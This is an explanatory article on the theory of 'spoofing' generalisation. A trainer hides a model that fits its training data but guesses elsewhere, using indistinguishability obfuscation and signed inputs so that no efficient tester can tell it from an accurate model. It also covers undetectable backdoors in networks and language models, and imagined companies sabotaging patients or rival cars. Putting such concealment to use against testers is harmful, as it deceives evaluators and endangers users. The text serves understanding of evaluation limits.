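# Models that fit their training data, fail on other inputs and cannot be told apart from accurate models

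## Fitting the training data without generalising: the question and its exact form

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with their correct labels and produces a program, the model, that assigns labels to inputs. The model *generalises* if it also gives correct labels to inputs that were not used to build it. People who build models normally want them to generalise. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, studied a dishonest trainer who deliberately produces a model that is right on every training example but no better than a coin toss overall, and hands it over with its complete code and the examples. They proved that, if certain assumptions from cryptography hold, no efficient procedure can tell such a model from a perfect one. They called the practice *spoofing*, by analogy with emails that have a faked sender.

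The *trainer*, who may be dishonest, builds and releases the model. The *tester* receives the model and the training examples and has to decide whether the model generalises. A *spoofed model* is right on its training examples, at chance or worse on other inputs, and hard to tell from an *accurate model*, which is right on the training examples and on all or nearly all other inputs. Ordinary learning theory does not include a dishonest trainer, but it supplies the vocabulary. It also includes a model that fits the definition of a spoofed model except that anyone can tell it from an accurate one.

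### Two kinds of error

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the basic notions with papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. She buys some papayas and records the colour, softness and taste of each. Her records form the *training set*, which consists of inputs x₁, …, xₘ (colour and softness) with labels y₁, …, yₘ (1 for tasty, 0 for not tasty). The *data distribution*, D, gives the probability of meeting each kind of papaya at the market. A *valid input* is one that D can produce, which excludes, for example, a bright blue papaya. The correct labels come from a function f, which the newcomer does not know.

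A model's *training error* is the share of the training set that it mislabels. If it gets two of fifty tasted papayas wrong, its training error is 4 per cent, which the taster can calculate herself. Its *generalisation error* is the probability that it mislabels a papaya newly drawn from D. She cannot calculate this because she knows neither D nor f, so she can only estimate it by tasting more papayas.

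A predictor can have zero training error and still have a high generalisation error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider a predictor that returns the recorded label if a papaya exactly matches one in the training set, and returns 0 otherwise. Its training error is zero on any sample. In their example the papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2, and the tasty ones fill an inner square of area 1. The predictor returns 1 only at finitely many points, which have no area, so it mislabels practically every tasty papaya and its generalisation error is exactly 1/2. This failure is called *overfitting*. The common remedy is to restrict the learner in advance to a limited class of predictors, such as those that label some rectangle of colours and textures as tasty. If the class is small enough for the size of the sample, a low training error makes a low generalisation error very likely.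 A tester who receives a finished model from somebody else has no such assurance, because the trainer was free to choose any program after seeing the data.

An ordinary neural network can also fit its training data perfectly and fail on other inputs. In the experiments of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard networks reached zero training error on images with randomly assigned labels, using the same architecture, size and training method as for real labels. They did no better than random guessing on test images, since the labels had no pattern to learn. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares networks that have each memorised the same random labels, and reports that they agree on the training examples but differ substantially on unseen inputs. So fitting the training set does not determine how a model behaves on other inputs, even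 when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

In practice, *held-out data*, meaning labelled examples that the trainer never saw, settles whether a model generalises. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to build a loan classifier. The bank keeps back some applications from the distribution on which it will use the classifier, and tests the classifier's accuracy on them. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this check as relatively easy to run. It is very likely to expose a spoofed model, since a model at chance labels ten new examples all correctly only about once in a thousand tries. However, the check needs *fresh data*, meaning valid inputs with correct labels that the trainer did not have when building the model. Examples that the trainer has already seen are no use, because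 the trainer can make the model right on them.

### Two cases in which fresh data is scarce

Moitra and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a pharmaceutical company runs a large study comparing drug A with drug B for a disease that depends on many genetic factors. It publishes the results with a complicated model for choosing between treatments. The model fits the study data perfectly, and doctors start to rely on it. But the company has designed the model to make wrong decisions for future patients from one subpopulation, and it profits by selling those patients a new drug C. Detecting this would require a second, independent study, which is prohibitively difficult to run.

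Chekroud (2018), in *Why Validation Matters*, examined how well models of the response to antipsychotic drugs carry over to unseen patients, using data on 1,511 patients from five multi-site randomised trials. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that a December 2022 review found fourteen machine-learning studies of schizophrenia, twelve with fewer than 1,000 subjects and nine with fewer than 500. Researchers with so few patients are understandably reluctant to set some aside for testing, but judging a model by its fit to the training data can badly mislead even honest researchers. In the same study, 384 training patients were enough for predictions that generalised when the model used 33 informative predictors. When many uninformative predictors were added, 1,414 patients were not enough, even though extra predictors often improve results on the training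 data. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, take validating a clinical model to mean showing that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied the data, which nobody can do cheaply for the drug company's model.

In the other case, a self-driving car company releases a set of images and a classifier that labels all of them correctly. The company has designed the classifier to mislabel new images with extreme lighting and weather. Its own cars run on different, proprietary software. Competitors adopt the classifier and lose the public's trust when their cars have fatal accidents. Fresh data is scarce in this case because the conditions are very rare, and a tester would have to wait for them to occur.

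Both stories are milder than the theorem, because the drug company's model fails on one subpopulation and the car company's classifier fails in rare conditions, while the theorem's model is at chance over the whole data distribution. The stories match the theorem if the distribution is restricted to the troublesome kind of case, such as images in freak weather. If the car company has collected and published a few of these images, its classifier is right on the published ones and no better than chance on the rest.

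### The lookup table

The obvious way for the company to build such a model is to use the papaya predictor again. The program stores the training set in a table. Given an input, it returns the stored label if the input is in the table and an arbitrary label otherwise. If it chooses the arbitrary label by tossing a new coin each time, a tester can expose it by entering the same input twice. A careful trainer therefore fixes the arbitrary labels beforehand, for example by computing them from the digits of the input.

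Whether this deceives anyone depends on what the tester may look at. With *black-box access*, a tester can run the model on inputs of his choice and see the answers, but cannot look inside. He enters the training examples and gets the right label every time. He enters other inputs and gets labels that he has no means of marking right or wrong. The table survives. With *white-box access* he also has the full description of the model, meaning the source code of a program or the weights and connections of a neural network. He opens the file, finds a list of the training examples followed by a rule for making up labels, and the deception is over. (In writing on attacks the two terms often describe what the attacker can do. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the power of the person looking for the trick, and that is the sense here.)

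The trainer can try to disguise the table as a polynomial. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that their papaya predictor, though it looks artificial, can be written naturally in this form. One such polynomial is minus the product of the squared distances between the input x and each training papaya with label 1 (tasty). It is zero if x is one of those papayas and negative everywhere else, so the rule "label 1 if the polynomial is at least zero" computes the same function as the table. The trainer can multiply out the product and publish a list of coefficients in which no papaya is visible. But the tester also has the training set, so he can multiply out the same product and compare the coefficients.

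Converting the table into a neural network does not help the trainer much either. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any Boolean circuit, the arrangement of AND and OR gates to which a program with fixed-length inputs reduces, has an equivalent neural network of the same depth. But if the conversion goes gate by gate, the tester can undo it gate by gate. The trainer could hide the table in a less obvious way, but the tester might then find a better way to inspect the network. To be safe, the trainer would need a way of hiding the table that defeats every method of inspection, including those not yet invented. Moitra and colleagues set out to determine whether one exists, and to state the question they needed a definition of "every method".

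### What an efficient tester can and cannot do

A tester with unlimited time can always tell such a model from an accurate one by going through every possible input, picking out the valid ones and checking what the model does on each. For inputs of 100 bits that means 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take some forty trillion years at a billion per second. Theoretical computer science counts an algorithm as feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that for inputs of length n it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n⁵. At n = 100, an algorithm with n³ steps needs only a million. Moitra and colleagues call polynomial-time algorithms *efficient*. This definition is broad, since it also includes algorithms that take n⁵⁰ steps, but the breadth makes a negative result stronger, because if every polynomial-time tester fails, so does every practical one,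 at least once n is large.

Two random objects are *computationally indistinguishable* if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. More exactly, the algorithm receives one of the two objects and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on the first object and on the second. For every such algorithm, this advantage must be *negligible*, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the reciprocal of every other polynomial.

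The standard example compares 200 tosses of a fair coin with 200 bits that a program has computed from a secret string of 100 random bits. The program can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible results, so true coin tosses almost never match any of its outputs. A tester could therefore separate the two by trying every starting string, but at a billion strings per second this would take about forty trillion years. If the program is a good pseudorandom generator, no polynomial-time tester can separate them. Similarly, a spoofed model would have to compute a very different function from an accurate model, yet no polynomial-time tester could tell the two apart by examining their code.

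### Strong spoofing

The definition of *strong spoofing* in Moitra and colleagues' paper is a kind of blind tasting. There is a finite set of possible inputs with two labels, 0 and 1, a distribution D on the inputs, and a correct labelling function f. (D and f may themselves come out of a random process.) The trainer is an efficient algorithm L. It receives m inputs X₁, …, Xₘ, drawn independently from D, with their correct labels, and it outputs a model f̂, which must itself be an efficient program. L strongly spoofs f if four conditions hold:

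1. The model is right on all the samples: f̂(Xᵢ) = f(Xᵢ) for every i.
2. With probability 1/2, the model is fully accurate, so that an input drawn from D gets its correct label with probability 1.
3. With probability 1/2, the model is accurate on exactly half the distribution, so that an input drawn from D gets its correct label with probability 1/2.
4. No efficient algorithm, given the labelled samples and f̂, determines which of these two cases holds with accuracy greater than 2/3.

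In the middle two conditions, the dishonest trainer tosses a coin and releases a perfect model half the time. No one expects a real cheat to do this, but it lets us measure how much the tester can learn from the model. If every model were bad, a tester who always answered "bad" would be right every time without learning anything from the model. When the two cases are equally likely, answering at random or always giving the same answer has an accuracy of 1/2, and only information about the model can raise it.

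The tester in the fourth condition has white-box access and the whole training set, but the bound of 2/3 is loose. A tester who was right 60 per cent of the time would not violate the definition, though he would have far more than the negligible advantage that computational indistinguishability allows. On its own, then, strong spoofing means only that nobody can reliably tell the models apart.

The third condition also corrects a common description of the result. Moitra and colleagues themselves write of a model that fits its training data "and nothing else", and Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their paper as being about a model that "mislabels everything else". Taken literally, the second phrase means that the model has zero accuracy on new inputs. The theorem gives an accuracy of exactly one half, which is chance with two labels. This figure includes the training examples. In the construction,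 the model is right on the training set and on just enough other valid inputs to bring the total to half of all valid inputs, so its accuracy on unseen inputs alone is very slightly below chance. With 2¹⁰⁰ valid inputs and a million training examples, the shortfall is less than one part in 10²⁴, which is too small to notice.

For a user, a model that performs at chance on new inputs is arguably worse than one that is always wrong on them. If a model with two labels were wrong on every new input, anyone who found this out could reverse its answers and be right every time. Reversing the answers of a model that is right half the time would still leave half of them wrong. The definition and the main theorem concern the model that is right half the time, though the proof extends to one that is wrong on every input outside the training set.

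### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible and that a *unique signature scheme* exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that two programs of equal size and running time that compute the same function become computationally indistinguishable. A unique signature scheme gives each message exactly one valid signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under these assumptions, for every input length n there is an efficient way to generate a learning task, consisting of a set of valid inputs and their correct labels, together with an efficient trainer that strongly spoofs the task when the data is uniform over the valid inputs. The number of training examples can be any polynomial in n, so a larger training set does not prevent spoofing as long as its size stays polynomial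 and the trainer sees all of it.

The second theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it applies only to a weaker tester, one limited to a fixed polynomial number of steps, say n³. For any such limit, there is a task on which a trainer with more computing time, though still polynomial, can produce good and bad models that the tester cannot tell apart. Moitra and colleagues call this *weak spoofing*, because a tester allowed more steps may succeed. The accuracies are also approximate, nearly 1 for the good models and nearly 1/2 for the bad ones.

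Both theorems are about tasks that Moitra and colleagues designed for the proofs. Spoofing is possible on these tasks, so without fresh data no efficient test of generalisation can work on every model for every task. The theorems don't establish that a trainer could spoof a given collection of X-rays or loan applications.

### Inputs that anyone can check and nobody can make

The first theorem also relies on a feature that Moitra and colleagues build into the task. The distribution is public, and anyone can check whether an input is valid, but nobody without a secret can generate a new valid input.

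Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. For example, a phone's maker signs each software update with a private key. Every phone carries the matching public key and can check the signature quickly, yet someone who reads out everything in the phone still cannot sign a new update. Under the usual definition of security, this holds even if the forger has valid signatures on many other messages of his choosing. In the strong construction, every valid input contains signatures. The tester knows the public key, so he can check any string. He also has m valid inputs, the training set, but to make one more he would have to forge a signature.

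The process that generates the data uses a secret that the trainer does not need. In the definition, L receives only labelled samples, so the dishonest trainer, like the tester, cannot produce a new valid input. The trainer can still write a program that would mislabel half of such inputs.

A tester could measure the model's accuracy on a few new valid inputs if he could draw them and knew their labels, but here he can't. He can still run the model on any string, but valid inputs are such a tiny share of all strings that he will not find a new one by chance, and on invalid strings the model returns a blank whether or not it generalises. The only labels he sees are those on the training set, which are correct, so he has only the model's code left to examine.

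The distribution is public and the inputs are checkable, even though a trainer would surely prefer a tester who knows less, because the result would otherwise be trivial. A tester who had no idea which inputs count could hardly judge how the model does on them, and his failure would reflect his ignorance of the task. Here he knows exactly where the model is supposed to work and can verify every example in the training set, but he lacks the computing power to find another example.

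It is less clear how well the assumption fits the two examples. For images, Moitra and colleagues have in mind that natural images are easy to recognise but that new samples from the right distribution are hard to generate. Image generators have since made the second claim less convincing for pictures in general, although a synthetic snowstorm is not quite a sample of what a car's camera will record on the road. The assumption fits the drug company's case less well. Anybody can write down a plausible genetic profile for an imaginary patient, but it is hard to learn which drug would have helped her, so labels are scarce here, whereas the theorem assumes that inputs are. In both examples, too, the obstacles are money, time or weather, which a determined regulator can overcome by paying for a second trial or waiting for snow, whereas no efficient tester can forge a signature on any budget.

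## Program obfuscation: what it hides and whether it exists

To *obfuscate* a program is to rewrite it so that it gives the same outputs but its code no longer shows how it works. Programmers do this informally by renaming variables and inserting useless steps, but a patient reader can usually undo it. A trainer who wants to hide a lookup table from every polynomial-time tester needs a method that is proven to work.

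### The ideal, and a program that defeats it

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) defines a perfectly obfuscated program as a *virtual black box*, meaning that whatever someone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also compute by only querying the original program. This would be ideal for a dishonest trainer, because a tester with the full code would know no more than a tester with black-box access, who cannot expose the lookup table.

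Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Their proof relies on being able to feed a program's code to another program, which isn't possible with a black box. They pick two secret strings, α and β, of k random bits each. Program C returns β if its input is α, and k zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the output is β and 0 otherwise.

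Someone who receives obfuscated versions of both programs can run D on the code of C, however scrambled they are, and get 1. If C had been replaced by a program Z that always returns zeros, he would almost certainly get 0, so he can use the code to tell C from Z. To tell them apart, someone who can only query the programs would have to guess α, the only input on which C returns anything but zeros, or send D a program that happens to return β on α. If k is 100, the probability that a million guesses include α is less than one in 10²⁴.

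To get a single program that defeats every obfuscator, Barak and colleagues merged C and D into one program with an extra input bit that selects between them. Anyone who has the merged code can split it and run the second half on the first, which in effect runs the program on itself. Circuits take more work, because a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length and its own description may be longer than that. From any program that computes the same function as one of the final merged circuits, a reader can quickly reconstruct the original source code. The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or has to hide only one bit of information. Mahmoody, Mohammed and Nematihaji, in *On the Impossibility of Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation in Idealized Models*, later showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that virtual black-box obfuscation remains impossible even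 if everyone can consult a shared random trapdoor permutation, an idealised version of a basic tool of public-key cryptography.

However, Barak and colleagues contrived these programs for the proof, and they left open whether obfuscators exist for narrower classes of useful programs. Their theorem means that the trainer cannot rely on a general tool that hides everything, but it does not rule out hiding a particular spoofed model.

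### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

The same paper proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, usually written *iO*. In the form that Moitra and colleagues use, an algorithm is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it turns every program M into a program Ob(M) that meets three conditions:

1. *Correctness.* Ob(M) gives the same output as M on every input.
2. *Polynomial slowdown.* There is one fixed polynomial p such that if M takes t steps on some input, Ob(M) takes at most p(t) steps on it.
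3. *Indistinguishability.* If M and M′ have the same length, give the same output on every input and take the same number of steps on each, then no polynomial-time algorithm can tell Ob(M) from Ob(M′) with more than a negligible advantage.

The third condition includes length and running time because obfuscating a longer or slower program may well produce a longer or slower result. A tester could then tell the two results apart without understanding either. The trainer can remove these differences by padding the programs.

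Take two formulas on three bits a, b and c:

- P: (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))
- Q: (a OR b) AND (c OR (a AND b))

Both return 1 exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1. They arrive at this answer differently. P accepts if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1 together with at least one of them. Q insists that a or b is 1, and then also wants either c or the other one. Each has two ANDs and two ORs. A tester who receives an obfuscated version of one of them can run it on all eight inputs and learn that it computes the majority of three bits. That much obfuscation never hides. But he should not be able to work out whether its author started from P or from Q. (Strictly speaking, the guarantee is about what happens as programs grow, so it means little for a formula with four gates.)

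With unlimited time, iO would be easy. Barak and colleagues point out that an obfuscator could go through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the right function. P and Q would then produce the same circuit, which could not reveal which of the two it came from. This search takes exponential time, so it is impractical for all but very small programs. An efficient obfuscator makes random choices, and its outputs for P and Q don't have to be identical, only indistinguishable to every polynomial-time algorithm. The survey chapter *Indistinguishability obfuscation* calls this "pseudocanonicalization", because P and Q are given the same standard form only as far as an efficient algorithm can tell.

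### The gap that spoofing has to bridge

Let R be a formula that agrees with P on every input except 111, where it returns 0. Because P and R differ on one of the eight inputs, the definition of iO gives no guarantee about them. No guarantee would be possible here, since a tester can tell them apart by trying 111. With longer inputs, a tester may have no realistic chance of finding an input on which two programs differ. For example, suppose a program contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and returns 1 if its input is one of those primes and 0 otherwise. It differs from a program that always returns 0 on only two inputs, which nobody will hit by chance. The third condition still does not apply to this pair, because it covers only programs that agree on every input.

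A spoofed model and an accurate one differ much more, because they disagree on half of all valid inputs. So Moitra and colleagues could not simply obfuscate both models and rely on the definition of obfuscation.

Spoofing would follow almost at once from a stronger assumption than iO. Barak and colleagues also defined this stronger notion, *differing-inputs obfuscation*, under which anybody who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they differ. Any input on which the spoofed and accurate models differ is a valid input outside the training set, and the tester would have to forge a signature to find one. Moitra and colleagues need only iO. They connect the two models through a long chain of intermediate programs, in which a tester who could tell two neighbouring programs apart could forge a signature.

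There is also a general reason to expect iO to be the right tool. Barak and colleagues proved that it hides the difference between two programs at least as well as any other method does, if the trainer first pads them to a suitable length. Suppose that some method H makes an accurate model A and a spoofed model B indistinguishable. Applying iO to H(A) and H(B) keeps them indistinguishable, because a tester who could tell the results apart could also tell H(A) from H(B) by running iO on them himself. Since H(A) computes the same function as A, obfuscating H(A) gives something indistinguishable from an obfuscated A padded to the same length. The same is true of B. The obfuscated, padded A and B are therefore indistinguishable from each other, and the trainer can use iO without knowing H. Somebody still has to prove, however, that the difference can be hidden at all.

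### Whether it exists

Barak and colleagues did not know whether efficient iO was possible. Garg and co-workers proposed the first candidate in 2013, and dozens of papers followed. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, all of these constructions needed assumptions that their designers had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai gave the first construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had introduced and studied for other reasons. There are four:

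- *Learning with errors.* Somebody publishes many random linear combinations of secret numbers, modulo a prime, and adds a small random error to each. The assumption is that the results look like random numbers. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret. This assumption dates from 2005, and it holds if certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case.
- *Learning parity with noise*, over large fields. The set-up is the same, but most of the results are exact and a few, in unknown places, are off by an arbitrary amount. The problem amounts to decoding a random error-correcting code, on which there has been almost no progress since the 1950s.
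- *Very simple pseudorandom generators.* These stretch n random bits into noticeably more bits (n to the power 1 + τ, for some τ above 0) that look random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Goldreich proposed such generators in 2000.
- *The SXDH assumption.* In two algebraic groups, linked by a special map between them and a third, nobody who sees gˣ and gʸ can tell gˣʸ from a random power of g. This too dates from 2005.

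All four assumptions have to hold against attackers with *subexponential* time, such as 2 to the power k^β for some small constant β above 0, where k measures the size of the problem. This grows faster than any polynomial, so the construction needs more than the usual security against efficient attackers. If the assumptions hold, iO exists for all programs of polynomial size. In a conference contribution also titled *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Lin (2021) reported a version by the same three cryptographers that needs only three assumptions.

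Nobody can prove these assumptions with present methods, so the existence of iO remains conditional on them, although they are credible. A large quantum computer would break one of them, SXDH. Wee and Wichs (2021), in *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling*, proposed a lattice-based scheme that might withstand quantum computers, but they could not derive its security from a standard assumption and had to formulate a new one.

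Later work has continued the same trade. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) replaced an especially computationally demanding step of earlier lattice schemes with simple matrix products. Its security proof rests partly on a new assumption, all-product LWE, and works in an idealised setting. The paper explains why a 2019 attack that exploits the rank of certain matrices does not apply to this assumption. That is some reassurance, but other new assumptions in this field also looked safe until somebody found an attack. The construction by Jain and colleagues supports the spoofing theorem better, because the theorem needs only that some efficient obfuscator exists, and any polynomial slowdown is acceptable.

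iO would also exist if cryptography were impossible. Jain and colleagues note that if efficient algorithms could solve all problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, they could also compute a standard form for every program, much like the alphabetical search above. Secure signatures would not exist in that case, and a tester could make as many valid inputs as he liked. This is one reason the theorem must also assume a signature scheme.

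### Whether anyone can use it

For somebody who wants to release a spoofed model this year, a polynomial slowdown can be as bad as an exponential one. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) includes a short survey of the overhead of obfuscation. In one early line of constructions, the obfuscated version of a formula of size s had a size of about s to the power 10.92, which later work reduced to s⁵. For a formula with a thousand gates, s⁵ is 10¹⁵, before constant factors. More recent results are much better in theory. In 2025 Ma, Dai and Shi achieved a size nearly proportional to the combined size of the original program and a proof that the two programs in question are equivalent, for cases where a short proof exists. Another 2025 construction makes the size of the obfuscated program depend only on the secret part of the program. These results describe how overhead grows with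 size, and the overhead for a small program can still be enormous.

Attempts to run obfuscators confirm this. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues implemented a simplified version of one of the early candidates in *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*. To keep it feasible, they left out a component that protects against one type of attack, so their obfuscator could handle only programs that read each input bit once. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called the construction from well-studied assumptions an amazing theoretical result, but said it would take several days to perform fairly simple calculations.

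The newest estimates are hardly more encouraging. Suegami and colleagues still write in their 2026 revision that iO "remains far from practical". They estimate that their matrix products make one stage of running the obfuscated program at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than before. That stage now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time, and practically all the time goes to the other stage, decryption in an underlying encryption scheme. If the faster stage took a nanosecond, one run would still take more than 10²⁴ seconds by this estimate, or about thirty quadrillion years.

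No public implementation can obfuscate a program of anywhere close to useful size. *Machina iO*, the roadmap of PSE, an Ethereum research group that works on Diamond iO, scheduled the obfuscation of programs with 64 or more input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and describes this goal as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". For much shorter inputs, one can publish a table of the program's answers to every input, which is a perfect obfuscation. Even 64 bits would be too few for a spoofed model, because in the strong construction the model has to check the signatures inside its input, and one secure signature typically takes up several hundred bits.

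### The accurate model is obfuscated too

Even if obfuscation took little compute, the theorem would compare two rather unusual objects. In the construction by Moitra and colleagues, the trainer obfuscates the model whether the coin toss picks the accurate or the spoofed one, so the tester always sees an obfuscated program. The proof shows that he cannot tell which model is inside, but not that he would confuse a spoofed model with an accurate network produced by ordinary training.

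*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes how to obfuscate a neural network by converting it into a Boolean circuit, applying indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. The new network's connections follow the gates of the obfuscated circuit, and it would be vastly larger than the original. The method isn't meant to make it resemble a network trained on data, so a tester with white-box access would presumably notice the difference immediately.

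This greatly limits the theorem's practical force, since the tester can simply refuse every obfuscated model. This policy requires no fresh data, and as long as he can recognise obfuscated code, he will reject every model from the strong construction. He will also reject accurate models whose owners have obfuscated them. However, the policy doesn't test generalisation, so he will still accept a network that has memorised random labels through ordinary training, because it looks ordinary. The theorem leaves open whether a trainer could produce a spoofed model that resembles an ordinary network closely enough to pass both this inspection and every other efficient one.

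The policy is only reasonable if honest trainers rarely obfuscate. At present they rarely can, because obfuscation takes so much computation, but they could have reasons to if it became practical. Kalavasis and colleagues, who use iO to hide backdoors, name two. A company may want to stop others from copying its methods, and a model's weights can reveal parts of its training data, which may include personal information. They therefore start from what they call an honest obfuscated pipeline, in which a company trains a model in any way it likes, obfuscates it and then releases it. They say that their constructions are purely theoretical. Barak and colleagues give an older example from software, in which Alice has found a faster way to factor large numbers and wants to sell a program that uses it for some weaker task, without revealing the method to the buyer.

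If such a pipeline became standard practice, an obfuscated file would no longer be suspicious in itself, and the theorem would apply fully to its contents.

In the spoofing cases, though, the drug company and the car company have already published their training data, so neither can claim that it must obfuscate its model to keep those data private. They could still claim to be protecting a trade secret. But iO hides only how a program computes its answers, and anyone who can run the program can still see those answers. A competitor who cared only about the model's predictions could query the obfuscated model on many patients and train a copy.

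## The construction: signed inputs and two programs that agree on the training set

The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation does not cover an accurate model and a spoofed one, because they disagree on half of the valid inputs. To get around this, Moitra and colleagues put a list of digital signatures into every valid input. Their task needs a special kind of signature and universal hashing, a simple method of shortening strings.

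### One signature per message

A signature scheme has three algorithms: the first generates the two keys, the second signs and the third checks. In many schemes the signer mixes in fresh random numbers, so someone who signs the same message twice gets two different signatures, both valid. A *unique signature scheme* excludes this. In the form that Moitra and colleagues use, three things must hold for every key pair that the first algorithm generates:

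1. The check accepts the signature that the signing algorithm computes for a message.
2. For the same message, the check rejects every other string.
3. A polynomial-time forger who can ask for signatures on any messages he likes has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message he has not asked about.

A small example with RSA, a public-key system, shows how a message can have exactly one signature. Let the public key consist of the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and suppose that a public function has turned the message into the number 4. A valid signature is a number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 33. Only 16 qualifies, since 16³ = 4096 = 124 × 33 + 4. Anyone can check this, but computing 16 directly requires the private key, 7, which gives the signature as the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33. With numbers this small, a forger can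 try all 33 candidates, or factor 33 and work out the private key. With a modulus of several hundred digits, nobody knows how to do either in a reasonable time.

Lysyanskaya, in *Unique Signatures and Verifiable Random Functions from the DH-DDH Separation*, points out that RSA signatures of this type are unique if the exponent is a prime larger than the modulus, whatever key a dishonest signer publishes. However, the security proof for these signatures treats the public function as perfectly random, which no real function is. Her 2002 scheme avoids this idealisation. It uses a group with a generator g in which, given gˣ and gʸ, it is easy to check whether an element equals gˣʸ but apparently hard to compute gˣʸ.

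The private key contains two secret numbers for each bit position, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1. The public key contains g raised to each of these numbers. To sign the string 101, the signer starts from g and raises it to the secret number for a 1 in the first position. She raises the result to the number for a 0 in the second position, and that result to the number for a 1 in the third. The signature consists of all three results. At each step only one group element is correct, and the easy check is enough to recognise it, so the signature is unique. (Before signing, an error-correcting code stretches the message, so that any two different messages differ in many positions.)

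The security of the scheme depends on an assumption that Lysyanskaya calls Many-DH. Under this assumption, someone who knows g raised to the product of every selection from a short list of secret numbers, except the full list, still cannot compute g raised to the product of them all. This is stronger than the usual Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns only two secret numbers. A large quantum computer would break both this scheme and RSA, but the spoofing theorem requires only that some unique signature scheme exists.

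Spoofing needs signatures to be unique for two reasons. Uniqueness means each random string belongs to exactly one valid input, which makes "half of the valid inputs" easy to define. The proof also extracts a forged signature one bit at a time, which makes sense only if each bit has a single correct value.

### Hashing with random matrices

A hash function turns a long string into a shorter one, so some strings must *collide*, meaning they get the same hash. *Universal hashing* keeps collisions rare by choosing the function at random from a family. For any two different strings, the probability that the chosen function makes them collide must be at most one over the number of possible hash values. For 10-bit hashes, this limit is 1 in 1,024.

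Random tables of zeros and ones form such a family. To hash a string of n′ bits to i bits, take a matrix B with i rows and n′ columns, and set each entry by tossing a coin. The hash of x is the product Bx, calculated modulo 2. In other words, each row of B picks out some of the bits of x, and the corresponding bit of the hash is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Take a matrix with the rows 1011 and 0110, and hash three numbers written as four-bit strings:

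- 3 is 0011. The first row picks out two 1s and the second picks out one, so the hash is 01.
- 9 is 1001. The first row picks out two 1s and the second none, so the hash is 00.
- 14 is 1110. Both rows pick out two 1s, so the hash is again 00.

So 9 and 14 collide under this matrix, and 3 collides with neither.

*Hashing* (Salavatipour, Romer and Madore, 2025) gives a short proof that such collisions are rare. Two different strings collide exactly when the columns of B at the positions where they differ add up to zero modulo 2. There is at least one such column, because the strings differ. Once all the other columns are fixed, the sum is zero only if this column takes one particular value. Its i entries come from i coin tosses, so the probability is 1 in 2ⁱ. In the example, 9 and 14 differ in the last three positions, where the columns of B are 01, 11 and 10, which add up to 00.

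Alon, Dietzfelbinger and colleagues find in *Linear Hash Functions* that these functions distribute a large set of strings among the hash values almost as evenly as completely random functions do. Spoofing needs only the bound for pairs of strings. Hashing with a binary matrix also requires only basic operations on bits, which helps because a model will have to recompute the hashes of every input it receives.

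The matrices contain no secret, and everyone who has a valid input can read them. The protection against forgery comes entirely from the signatures.

### Building a valid input

Before any data exist, the process that generates the task creates one key pair and draws a random matrix B⁽ⁱʲ⁾ for every i and j from 1 to n′. The matrix B⁽ⁱʲ⁾ has i rows, so there are n′ matrices for each hash length from 1 bit to n′ bits. The keys and matrices then stay the same for all inputs. To make one valid input, the key holder proceeds as follows:

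1. Draw a random string x of n′ bits.
2. Write the public key after it, and then all the matrices.
3. For each pair i, j, calculate the hash B⁽ⁱʲ⁾x, fill it up with zeros to n′ bits, and append the numbers i and j. This is the message to be signed.
4. Sign each of these n′² messages with the private key and append the signatures.
5. Add zeros until the whole string has the required length n.

For a given n, the task uses the largest n′ for which everything fits.

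With n′ = 4, there are sixteen matrices and sixteen signatures. Suppose the matrix in the example above is B⁽²¹⁾, the first of the four with two rows. The hash of 9 is 00, so the message is 0000 followed by the numbers 2 and 1. The hash of 14 is the same, so the inputs for 9 and 14 contain the same signature in this position. For 3, the message starts with 0100, which requires a different signature. The message includes i and j so that nobody can reuse one matrix's signature for another.

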